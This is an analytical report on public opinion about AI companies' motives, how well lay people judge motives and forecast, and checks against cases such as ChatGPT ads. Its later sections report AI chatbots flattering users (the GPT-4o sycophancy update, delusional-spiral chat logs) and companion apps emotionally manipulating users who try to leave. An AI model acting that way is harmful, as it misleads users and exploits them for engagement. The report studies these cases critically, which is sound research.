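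In Verasight's American survey, 45% agreed that they trusted AI tools to give them accurate information. The difference between countries may be real, but the American question covered all information at once, and people can be happy to ask a chatbot about bin collections without wanting to rely on it for everything.

Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that questions people around the world every two months, show the same split between product and maker. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that people "trust the tools while distrusting the companies that build them" and that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that family doctors and public research institutions were the only actors people trusted more than their chatbots. A person can find that a chatbot is usually right about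 medication doses and still suspect its maker of wanting their medical data, so a rise in trust in chatbots would be poor evidence that people think better of AI companies' aims.

Some of the largest international comparisons are about trust in governments rather than in AI companies. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) measures how much people in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. In the surveys that Stanford HAI compiled, people in Southeast Asia were consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe were more skeptical. These results don't show where people think best of AI companies, since a Singaporean could trust the government to regulate AI and still have a low opinion of the companies it regulates.

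### How the wording changes the answers

None of these pollsters tested different wordings of a motive question on random halves of a sample, so comparing polls mixes the effect of wording with differences in date, sample and subject. But some of the likely effects of wording are large.

The number of motives people can choose probably matters most. Suppose 100 respondents all think that AI companies mainly want power but also want to advance medicine. If a poll asks yes or no about each purpose, as CBS's did, both score 100%. If it asks for the main purpose, power scores 100% and medicine scores zero. CBS's 71% for scientific and medical advancements could therefore include very few people who think science is the companies' main goal. Similarly, Verasight's 9% for protecting the public doesn't include everyone who saw that as a motive for the proposals. Another 15% gave it equal weight,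 and some of the 43% may have considered it secondary.

The CBS results also show only "yes" and "no", whereas a third of Verasight's respondents said they were unsure. If a third of CBS's respondents had done the same, drawn proportionally from both sides, the share saying that companies want more power would fall from 78% to about 52%, and the share denying it from 22% to about 15%. The balance of opinion would be the same, but a headline would report that about half of Americans hold this view rather than nearly eight in ten.

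Verasight asked people whom they would trust more, "if you had to pick," to determine whether an AI model was safe. Even with that wording, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the U.S. government and 14% chose Anthropic, the company in question.

Offering a middle option has a similar effect. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% saw more harm and 9% saw more good. Quinnipiac's September question about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives had no such middle category in its reported results, with 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good. Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in the first poll and by about three to two in the second. Roser compared five American surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, so the direction of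 opinion is much more dependable than the size of the gap.

Leading statements are harder to correct for. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (July 2026) found that 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts agreed with a single statement that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products", manipulate politics, and maximize profits at everyone else's expense. Another 22% chose a more positive statement. Someone who thought chatbots were addictive but had no view on corruption had to accept the whole negative statement or choose the positive one.

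In the same survey, 65% had an unfavorable view of AI companies and 23% had a favorable one, almost exactly the same split. People may have picked the statement that matched their general feeling about the companies. If so, the result adds little to the favorability question and doesn't show that 65% of people believe each of the accusations.

Verasight ran one randomized wording experiment, on a proposed law that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Half of the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and about 69% without it. With around 845 people in each half, this difference could be chance. The same design would work well for questions about motives. Half of the sample could tick all the purposes that apply from a list, and the other half could choose the main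 one.

How a pollster recruits respondents can greatly affect the results. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be unreliable. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. The two main polls about AI companies' motives carry some of this risk, because YouGov's panel is opt-in and Verasight recruits partly through random mailings and texts and partly through targeted online advertising. Both weight their samples to resemble the population, which helps with differences in age or education but can't fix careless or false answers.

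Polls of a publication's own readers are much less useful. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reported that most Epoch Times readers think AI's risks outweigh its rewards. That may be true of those readers, but we can't infer from it what other people think.

It is easy to check who paid for a poll but hard to isolate how the funding affected the results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the company paid for its June survey itself. Verasight sells surveys, so it gains from an eye-catching result but has no obvious stake in which way the result goes. Anthropic has a stake in the result of its own poll, which found that Americans "want accountability from the companies building" AI. That finding suits a company that presents itself as the careful one in its industry, even though it seems to go against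 Anthropic's interests.

Navigator, a progressive project that runs polls and advises on political messages, found that 65% of respondents viewed AI companies unfavorably. That falls between the 59% in Pew's survey who had little or no confidence in companies and the 74% in Quinnipiac's who had little or no trust in their leaders. The comparison is rough because the questions and populations differ, but it suggests that the result on this plainly worded question isn't unusual. Navigator's politics are easier to see in its choice to test the "corrupt elite" statement.

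## How good are ordinary people at forecasting and at judging motives?

Most people who gave a view in Verasight's June poll thought AI companies were proposing rules mainly for their own benefit. They may be right, but psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives others. Ordinary people are, however, surprisingly good at forecasting elections. Both findings matter because predicting what a developer will aim for requires both a forecast and a judgment about motives.

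### How much money matters to other people

In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked participants whether they would give blood for free or for $15, and what percentage of their peers would. According to the psychology newsletter Experimental History, 63% said they would give for free and 73% for $15, a difference small enough to be chance. But participants guessed that only 32% of their peers would give for free, and that payment would roughly double that share.

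The "actual" figures are what people said they would do, and no blood was collected. Some of the 63% would surely not have turned up, so the low prediction of 32% may have been closer to real behavior. But Miller and Ratner's main claim is about the effect of payment, which was 10 points in people's own answers and about 30 points in their predictions.

*Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Brick, Fillon and colleagues, 2021) repeated the blood study with about 800 people in the United States and 800 in Britain. In both countries, participants again overestimated the effect of payment, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 standard deviations in the United States and 0.84 in Britain. As before, participants' estimates were compared with people's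 stated intentions and opinions.

Evidence from real blood drives gives less support to what people say about themselves. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study of nearly 100,000 donors at 72 American Red Cross drives in northern Ohio, half of which offered gift cards. Among people who had donated before, an advertised $5 card raised the likelihood of giving by 26%, and a $10 card raised it by 52%. These are relative increases, so a drive that would draw 100 past donors without a card would draw about 152 with a $10 card.

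In Miller and Ratner's study, by the same relative measure, people's answers about themselves implied that $15 would bring in 16% more donors, while their guesses about their peers implied roughly 100% more. The effect of the gift cards falls between these figures. So people probably overestimate how much money influences others, but part of the gap may arise because they underestimate how much it influences them. AI company executives may likewise underestimate its influence on themselves when they say that revenue won't affect their decisions.

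People also disagree about what counts as self-interest. Writers at ProSocial World argue that self-interest does shape political attitudes, and that researchers miss this when they treat conflicts over group preferences or ways of life as something separate. The same problem arises when a company turns down revenue to protect its reputation. This would count as a sacrifice in a study that measured only money, but a cynic could still call it self-interest.

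### What people think motivates workers

In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, the organizational researcher Chip Heath (1999) studied what people think motivates others at work. He asked 74 business students at the University of Chicago to rank eight motives by how much each mattered to them personally. Four were extrinsic, meaning they come from outside the person (pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager), and four were intrinsic (learning new things, developing skills, accomplishing something worthwhile and feeling good about oneself).

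The students then predicted the average rankings given by their classmates and by managers and customer service staff at a Citibank unit. Heath, who had rankings from all three groups, promised $10 to students whose predictions were accurate enough. The last column shows the average correlation between a student's predicted order and the group's actual order. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

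| Group | Students who predicted an extrinsic motive would come first | Predicted rank of pay | Actual rank of pay | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 32% | 2nd | 4th | 0.47 |
| Citibank managers | 54% | 1st | 7th | −0.02 |
| Citibank customer service staff | 85% | 1st | 7th | −0.30 |

Only 22% of the students put an extrinsic motive first for themselves. About half of them expected to win the $10, but 12% won it. If they had assumed that everyone else shared their priorities, 62% would have won.

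The negative correlation is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use lay judgments of motives, because it means the students' predictions for customer service staff were worse than a random order would have been. Students who were merely too cynical might have overrated all the extrinsic motives a little and still got most of the order right.

Heath's students aren't typical of the public, but he points to a similar pattern in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. On average, respondents rank important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment as the most valuable aspect of a job, and pay typically comes third. Yet in the late 1980s, 73% said large differences in pay were necessary to get people to work hard.

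Heath had 47 other business students also rate how admirable each motive was. Even after he accounted for those ratings, the students thought that other people cared more than they did about extrinsic rewards, so the bias seems to involve more than people liking to think they are nobler than others. Working with someone doesn't seem to remove the bias, because Heath also found it in a field study at Citibank among people who had plenty of experience with those they were judging.

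People seem to judge someone's motives with less bias when they like that person's job. In another experiment, students read descriptions of real classmates' most recent jobs. Those who found a job appealing thought its holder was about as responsive to extrinsic rewards as they were, while those who didn't showed a clear bias toward seeing the holder as more responsive. People who find AI research dull or objectionable may therefore be especially likely to think AI researchers do it for the money.

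As in the blood study, the "actual" motives in Heath's study are self-reported. A bank clerk who ranks pay seventh might still leave for a 10% raise at another bank. Heath measured how well people predict what others say about their motives, so the same test on AI researchers would show at most whether the public can predict the researchers' answers.

### Profit and harm

Beliefs about companies are more relevant here than beliefs about clerks. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) tested whether people think profit and social good conflict. In the first of its seven studies, Americans judged companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue. The more profit people thought a company made, the more harmful they thought it was to society, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Bhattacharjee worked. The second study found the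 same pattern for whole industries.

The British Psychological Society, however, reports in its summary of the research that companies with higher profits tend to contribute more to society by outside measures, for example through environmental responsibility and philanthropy. If so, the public is wrong about the direction of the relationship as well as its size. Someone who used perceived profit to identify the most harmful companies would tend to pick the wrong ones.

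That comparison is imperfect because participants were judging a company's overall harm, while philanthropy and environmental policies are only part of a company's effect on the world. A tobacco company could score well on both and still do enormous damage. Profitable companies can also afford to give more away, so the correlation doesn't show that seeking profit makes a company behave well.

The later studies used hypothetical organizations, whose facts the researchers could control. Participants thought an organization did more harm when it was labeled "for-profit" instead of "non-profit." In a *Harvard Business Review* article, which NextBillion's *People Think Companies Can’t Do Good and Make Money* reproduces in part, the researchers say that American adults also consistently expected harmful practices to increase profit.

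Bhattacharjee and colleagues think people make this mistake because they readily see that a company can earn more by cheating its customers, but overlook that it can also earn more by making something customers want to buy again. The last three studies support this explanation. According to an abstract quoted by the Acton Institute, a group that advocates free markets, asking participants to think carefully about long-run incentives weakened their anti-profit beliefs. Asking them to think about the short run changed nothing, which suggests that people already have the short run in mind.

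Barcellos and Emett (2025), in *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, asked 1,225 American adults how common misconduct is among public companies and found a related kind of pessimism. On average, respondents thought that 47% of companies had published unreliable financial statements in the past year that they had corrected or should have corrected. Historically, about 6% of companies have actually issued corrections each year.

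The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because respondents were also counting companies that should have corrected their accounts and never did. But even if only one in three unreliable statements led to a correction, the true rate would be 18%, still far below 47%. Some respondents may also have had no idea and moved the slider near the middle, in which case the 47% reflects ignorance as much as cynicism.

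Barcellos and Emett also found that people's cynicism depends on cues that companies can easily send. Participants in one experiment read either that many companies think their only social responsibility is to increase profits, or that many think their responsibility extends further. Both versions included adapted quotations from real companies. People who read the second version were less cynical about the companies quoted, although they had learned nothing about how those companies behave.

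This is a problem for AI, where several leading developers describe their mission as benefiting humanity. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* notes that people distinguish companies that care about profit from those that care about helping society. This is a first step towards discrimination in the forecasting sense. But if people base the distinction on mission statements, they will mostly be judging how well those statements are written.

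### Why AI companies might deserve more cynicism

Miller, Ratner and Heath studied individuals, so their findings don't show that the public is too cynical about AI developers. A company can behave differently from the people who work there. Even if everyone in a laboratory joined out of curiosity about the science, the company might still rush out a product to avoid running out of money.

The anti-profit studies mostly concern established companies in ordinary markets. The standard argument that profit encourages good behavior depends on customers noticing harm and going elsewhere, and on the company surviving long enough to lose their business. Both conditions are less likely to hold when developers are in a close race and few binding rules apply. An AI system can harm people who never bought it, and buyers can't easily see how carefully a company tested its model.

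A made-up example shows how a race can change the calculation. Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests would gain a company $10 million now and cost it $3 million a year in lost business for the next five years. If the company is sure to survive, the loss is $15 million and skipping the tests is a bad idea. Now suppose it thinks that each year it has only a 50% chance of staying in the race, and that the lost business won't matter if it drops out. The expected loss falls to

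3 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125) ≈ $2.9 million

and skipping the tests pays. The owners are no greedier than before. They just have less of a long run to protect, so the participants who thought only about the short run would have come closer to predicting what this company does.

Beliefs about rivals can make this worse. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) examines Miller's later idea that people share a folk theory about self-interest, which Miller says also affects their behavior. Barcellos and Emett cite a related experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players were more likely to betray each other when researchers called it the Wall Street Game than when they called it the Community Game. An AI company that wrongly expects its rival to cut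 corners might cut corners too, and the cynical prediction would then come true.

Competition could also discourage failures and broken promises, because businesses that buy AI systems may drop a supplier after one embarrassing failure, and researchers with job offers from several companies can leave one that breaks its promises. So the objection shows that we can't use the bias found in other settings to decide how far to discount the public's cynicism about AI developers, but it doesn't show that the cynicism is justified.

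### Why voters can forecast elections

The best evidence in favor of lay forecasts comes from political science research on citizen forecasting. In these surveys, people predict who will win an election instead of saying whom they intend to vote for, as they do in most polls.

Andreas Graefe, in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (2014), collected 217 surveys that asked people who they expected to win American presidential elections from 1932 to 2012. In 89% of them, most respondents picked the eventual winner. In the last hundred days before the elections from 1988 to 2012, these surveys were also more accurate than ordinary polls, prediction markets, statistical models and expert judgment.

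*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2011) compared how well people's voting intentions and their expectations about the winner predicted 345 state-level results in presidential elections. The same respondents answered both questions. The candidate whom most respondents in a state expected to win did win 81% of the time, while the candidate with the most support among them won 69% of the time.

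The likely reason is that people predicting the winner can also draw on the polls and on what they have heard from friends, relatives and coworkers, while people saying whom they support report only their own preference. Rothschild and Wolfers calculated that people answered as if each had polled about twenty friends.

A simple calculation shows why that helps. Suppose 52% of a state's voters support Smith. In a random sample of 101 voters, Smith would have a majority only about 66% of the time. Now suppose each of the 101 people considers their own vote and those of 20 randomly chosen friends, and predicts that whoever leads in this group will win. About 57% of people will then predict a Smith victory, and a majority of the sample will do so about 93% of the time. Asking for predictions works better because the 101 interviews then collect information about up to 2,121 votes.

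People's friends aren't a random sample. Democrats mostly know Democrats, and people also tend to expect the result they want. Rothschild and Wolfers corrected for these biases well enough to get good forecasts even from very lopsided samples, such as only the people who planned to vote for one party.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Averaging many answers works because one person's error tends to cancel another's, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, however many people a pollster interviews. Before the 2016 presidential election, most Americans expected Hillary Clinton to win. They had seen the same polls and heard the same commentary, so asking another thousand of them would have improved the forecast very little.

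Suppose that individual forecasts typically miss by σ, that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, and that N people answer. If people are equally likely to miss in either direction, the typical error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If 2,000 people make independent errors (ρ = 0) with a standard deviation (σ) of 20 percentage points, their average estimate typically misses by less than half a point. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises the typical miss to 6.3 points, about the same as for ten people with independent errors.

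People's opinions about AI companies are probably much less independent than their opinions about who will win a local election. Each voter knows different people who will vote, and so has some separate information about the likely result. Very few people know anyone who decides what OpenAI trains its models to do. Most rely on the same news coverage and, if the psychologists are right, share an exaggerated idea of how much self-interest explains people's behavior. A large poll would measure that shared impression very precisely without making it more accurate.

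Averaging people's predictions is more promising when the question concerns things that users experience separately. One user might notice that a chatbot now ends every answer with a question, while another notices that it mentions a paid plan more often. An average of their predictions about the product could reflect more information than any single user has. Averaging doesn't have this advantage for questions about unpublished training rewards.

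### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Researchers have compared the public with specialists most directly on technology. In Anthropic's survey, the largest recent comparison of the public with people who build AI, 39% of American adults and 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

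The survey compares two groups' predictions about technology. Despite its title, it doesn't measure the expectation gap between "should" and "will." According to a Korean-language summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), it covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do. They disagreed about how fast it will improve. American workers expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up an average of 28% of their working hours by 2030, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

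Workers and staff reason alike about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public's forecast is not especially cautious. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's answers implied 5.4% economic growth in 2030, which would be extraordinarily fast for the United States. The median for staff was 17.1%.

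Nobody can score these forecasts until 2030. Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology, including models the public hasn't used. They also chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress, and many presumably own shares in it. Their experience may also not carry over to other jobs. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults.

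In other comparisons, too, the public usually expects slower change than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asks the same questions about AI of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In the first results, the superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, while the public tended to expect less progress. Stanford HAI reports that experts expect 30% of American adults to use AI companions daily by 2040, while the public expects 20%.

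Stanford HAI also gives forecasts of the share of American work hours that will involve help from generative AI by 2030. The public estimates 10%, and experts estimate 80%. Because the experts' figure is so high that it may be a misprint, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The public's caution about adoption doesn't extend to jobs. In the same report, 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. These views can be consistent, for example if people think employers will use AI mainly to replace staff rather than assist them. But together they mean that the public isn't simply less impressed by AI than experts are.

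Expertise hasn't guaranteed accurate forecasts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3% that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. On this one question, the two averages had squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84, worse than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

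One question isn't enough to show which of the two groups forecasts better. But the superforecasters, who had made their reputations mostly on questions about politics and world events, still made a large mistake about AI.

### From technology to company conduct

There is good reason to expect a similar gap between forecasting technology and forecasting what companies will do with it. Many laboratories contribute to progress in AI, so if one fails to build something, another may build it a few months later. Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores or computing power without knowing much about any particular company. But whether OpenAI keeps its promise about time spent depends on a few people, who could quickly change their minds.

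Unlike the results of a mathematics contest, a company's conduct can also change in response to predictions about it. If a newspaper reports that most people expect a developer to weaken its safety policy, the developer may keep the policy to prove them wrong, or it may decide that it has no good reputation left to protect and weaken the policy.

Forecasting AI capabilities and forecasting company behavior also draw on different experience. An engineer who correctly predicts next year's models may know little about how investors pressure a board. Someone who has never heard of a benchmark may have watched several free services fill up with ads, and could make a sensible guess about the next one. The public's caution about Nobel-level AI and its success in predicting elections are therefore weak evidence of how well it judges companies. Its record of predictions about AI developers is a more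 direct test.

Insiders have an advantage in forecasting their employer's conduct because they know its plans. But Anthropic's staff would be predicting their own and their friends' behavior, and people in the blood study described themselves much more generously than they described others. Asking staff at each company to predict what its rivals will do would make the comparison fairer.

Mistakes about technology can lead to wrong predictions about companies. Suppose Maria thinks AI will remain a useful office tool until 2040, and therefore expects developers to keep their safety promises, since breaking them would gain little. If AI can do most office work by 2030, the reward for being first to build it will be far larger than she imagined. She could be wrong about which promises the companies will keep even if she understands their motives perfectly.

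## Have people's expectations of AI developers come true?

No one seems to have systematically checked whether the public's expectations of AI developers came true. That would require many predictions by ordinary people, each with a date, a probability and a criterion for judging the outcome, and pollsters seldom ask for any of these in surveys about AI companies. In 2025, for instance, YouGov found that 66% of British users of generative AI were open to ads in it, while 21% would rather pay to avoid them. ChatGPT began showing ads the next year, but this doesn't make the answers right or wrong, because YouGov had asked what people would accept rather than what they thought would happen.

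Companies' aims are also mostly hidden, and the cases that become public are a skewed sample. Journalists investigate scandals, while a company that drops its plans for an addictive feature has little reason to announce it. Judging people's expectations by the famous cases therefore probably makes cynics look more accurate than they are.

Only two groups made predictions that could be scored by a fixed rule. Traders, who weren't a sample of the public, bet on whether ChatGPT would carry ads by a certain date. Participants in a laboratory experiment predicted an AI model's choices rather than a company's. For self-driving cars, flattery, companion apps and social media, the evidence only lets us compare people's opinions with what companies did.

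### Carmakers and their passengers

In the 2015 study of self-driving cars, the median respondent predicted that cars' programming would come fairly close to minimizing casualties. Nobody can check this prediction, because carmakers don't publish where their software would fall on the study's scale.

Public statements by developers of self-driving cars have differed. In October 2016, the magazine *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, as saying that if one person could be saved with certainty, the car should save the person inside it. Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, then said that the quotation misrepresented its position, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives against each other. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until 2016, had said that Google's cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians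 and cyclists, then other vehicles, then things that don't move.

Von Hugo gave a technical reason for protecting the passenger that doesn't depend on sales. He argued that a car can't predict what will happen to the people it swerves to avoid. A cynic could still say that he revealed the real plan of a company that sells cars to passengers. A forecaster would need to consider the law as well as a carmaker's preferences, because German law has barred autonomous cars since 2021 from weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age.

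### Ads in ChatGPT

The history of ads in ChatGPT is much easier to check. The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026) dates Sam Altman's "last resort" remark at Harvard to May 2024, rather than October, and reports that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers, so anyone who predicted in 2024 that ads would eventually come was right.

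The timing was harder to predict. On Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, 1,419 traders bet on whether OpenAI would put ads in ChatGPT or a similar model by the end of 2025. The rules, which Struct reproduces, are a good example of a resolution criterion. A release limited to one region or group of users would count, but a private test or an announcement wouldn't. The ads appeared 40 days after the deadline, and the "yes" price in the last listed trades implied about a 0.1% chance of a release in time.

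Traders also bet on whether OpenAI would introduce ads before March 31, 2026. On January 15, they put the chance at 37% (Dalal, 2026, *OpenAI Ads Possible In Q1, Polymarket Says*). OpenAI announced its plans the next day. The squared error of the 37% forecast is (0.37 − 1)² ≈ 0.40, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Someone who had assumed the worst both times would have scored 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, an average of 0.50, while the traders averaged 0.20. This comparison favors the traders, because the December prices come from the very end of the betting, when the answer was almost certain.

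OpenAI has started testing ads in ChatGPT, but that doesn't settle whether it will let them shape the product. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three things that "will always remain true": answers stay independent and unbiased, conversations stay private, and people keep meaningful control. But the company's pledges to keep ads away from under-18s, and from topics such as health and politics, apply "during our test". If OpenAI later shows ads to 17-year-olds, some people will say it broke a promise, while the company can point out that it never made a permanent one. A forecaster would have to decide beforehand whether to count that as a broken promise.

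The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) raises the question of whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to OpenAI's business. It may be too early to tell. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar a year per weekly user, although many don't see ads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers by October. The incentive to weaken the safeguards will grow with ad revenue, so keeping them in 2026 would be weak evidence that OpenAI will still keep them in 2030.

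OpenAI says that ads pay for free access. People who predicted that the company would pursue revenue and people who predicted that it would pursue wide access could both say the ads prove them right.

People's predictions about their own reactions are also hard to check. In January 2026, 63% of 1,085 American adults told the polling company Ipsos that ads would make them trust AI search results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its ads, but it didn't give the figures or explain how it measured trust.

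### The flattering update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o could seem to confirm that AI companies put engagement ahead of users' welfare, but OpenAI describes it as a mistake. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it added that each change to the model had looked beneficial individually, and that none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

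Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled the team after A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, showed that people kept coming back.

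OpenAI says only that the users in those tests seemed to like the model. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because OpenAI lists "usage patterns", thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences among the things such tests measure. Return visits probably influenced the decision, but neither account shows how much.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions within two days and then withdrew the update, whereas a complete cynic would have expected the company to keep a model that users liked. OpenAI also committed to blocking future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B tests look good. Embarrassment might explain the quick reversal just as well as concern for users.

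OpenAI's later conduct doesn't settle the matter either. That October, the company's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to The Decoder. A person who asks one useful question a day counts as a daily user, so this target is compatible with OpenAI's claim that it doesn't optimize for time spent, but it does give the company a reason to favor whatever brings people back.

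Flattery and affection may be among those things. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and conversations tended to go on much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers sought out people who had had bad experiences, so the logs can't show how common such conversations are. Affection may be a result of long conversations as well as a cause.

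### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most earn more when people use them more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran 200 of these conversations for each app, and two of the researchers checked whether the companion's replies to the farewells used emotional manipulation.

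| App | Showed ads | Manipulative replies (out of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0 | 0% |

The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and pretending to hold the user back physically.

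The study's headline figure of 37% is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps. With Flourish included, the figure is 31%. A language model wrote the farewells, although the abstract calls them "real," so the audit measured how apps respond to a goodbye, not how often people get such a response. In logs from Flourish, from an older chatbot and from an earlier laboratory study, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

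A forecaster would learn more from the differences between apps than from the average. De Freitas and colleagues expected Flourish to behave well because it is a mental health app and a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it did. But someone who expected apps with ads to be the most manipulative would have been badly wrong about Chai, which showed ads and had the lowest rate of manipulation among the other five apps.

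The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In an experiment with 1,161 people, each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received a randomly chosen reply. People who got a polite farewell stayed, on average, another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics tested kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

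The researchers found that curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In about three-quarters of the continued conversations they read, users repeated that they wanted to go. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticize it to others. A company would be tempted to keep these tactics if it tracked the length of each session, but might not be if it tracked cancellations.

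Some of these companies may design their companions to be clingy, but the audit doesn't establish this. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create Character.ai's characters. A possessive boyfriend character might object to a goodbye because his creator wrote him that way, or because the underlying model learned from romantic fiction. The company might also have noticed that clingy characters do well and left them alone. Nobody asked the public to predict the rates beforehand either, so the audit shows only that a cynical view of companion apps fits some of them much better than others.

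### The precedent of social media

Many people's suspicions about chatbots presumably come from their experience of social media, where researchers have had longer to compare beliefs with evidence. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans about which kinds of posts are likely to go viral and which should. Participants thought divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They also thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. Most participants agreed on this, and their politics made little difference.

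These answers resemble an expectation gap, except that they describe what happens now, not what people expect to happen. But they are about what spreads on social media, and a person can think outrage spreads because other users enjoy it, not because of the company's aims.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested part of the belief on Twitter by comparing the tweets that its engagement-based algorithm picked for users with those they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm showed people more emotional tweets and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said this content made them feel worse about their opponents. They also didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. Two of the researchers, Pandey and Milli, note that the experiment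 required no collaboration with the platform, so outsiders can sometimes test what a product optimizes even when its maker won't discuss it.

The public was therefore right about divisive content, at least on Twitter at that time. This comparison doesn't test the belief about misinformation. It also doesn't show that the public had much foresight, since people had been reading for years that social media companies profit from outrage.

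The result also doesn't show what Twitter intended. A company that aims for clicks and replies can promote hostility without meaning to, much as OpenAI says thumbs-up clicks led to flattery. A defender of the algorithm could add that people's clicks reflect what they want more accurately than their survey answers do. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead, they found less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that reinforced what users already believed.

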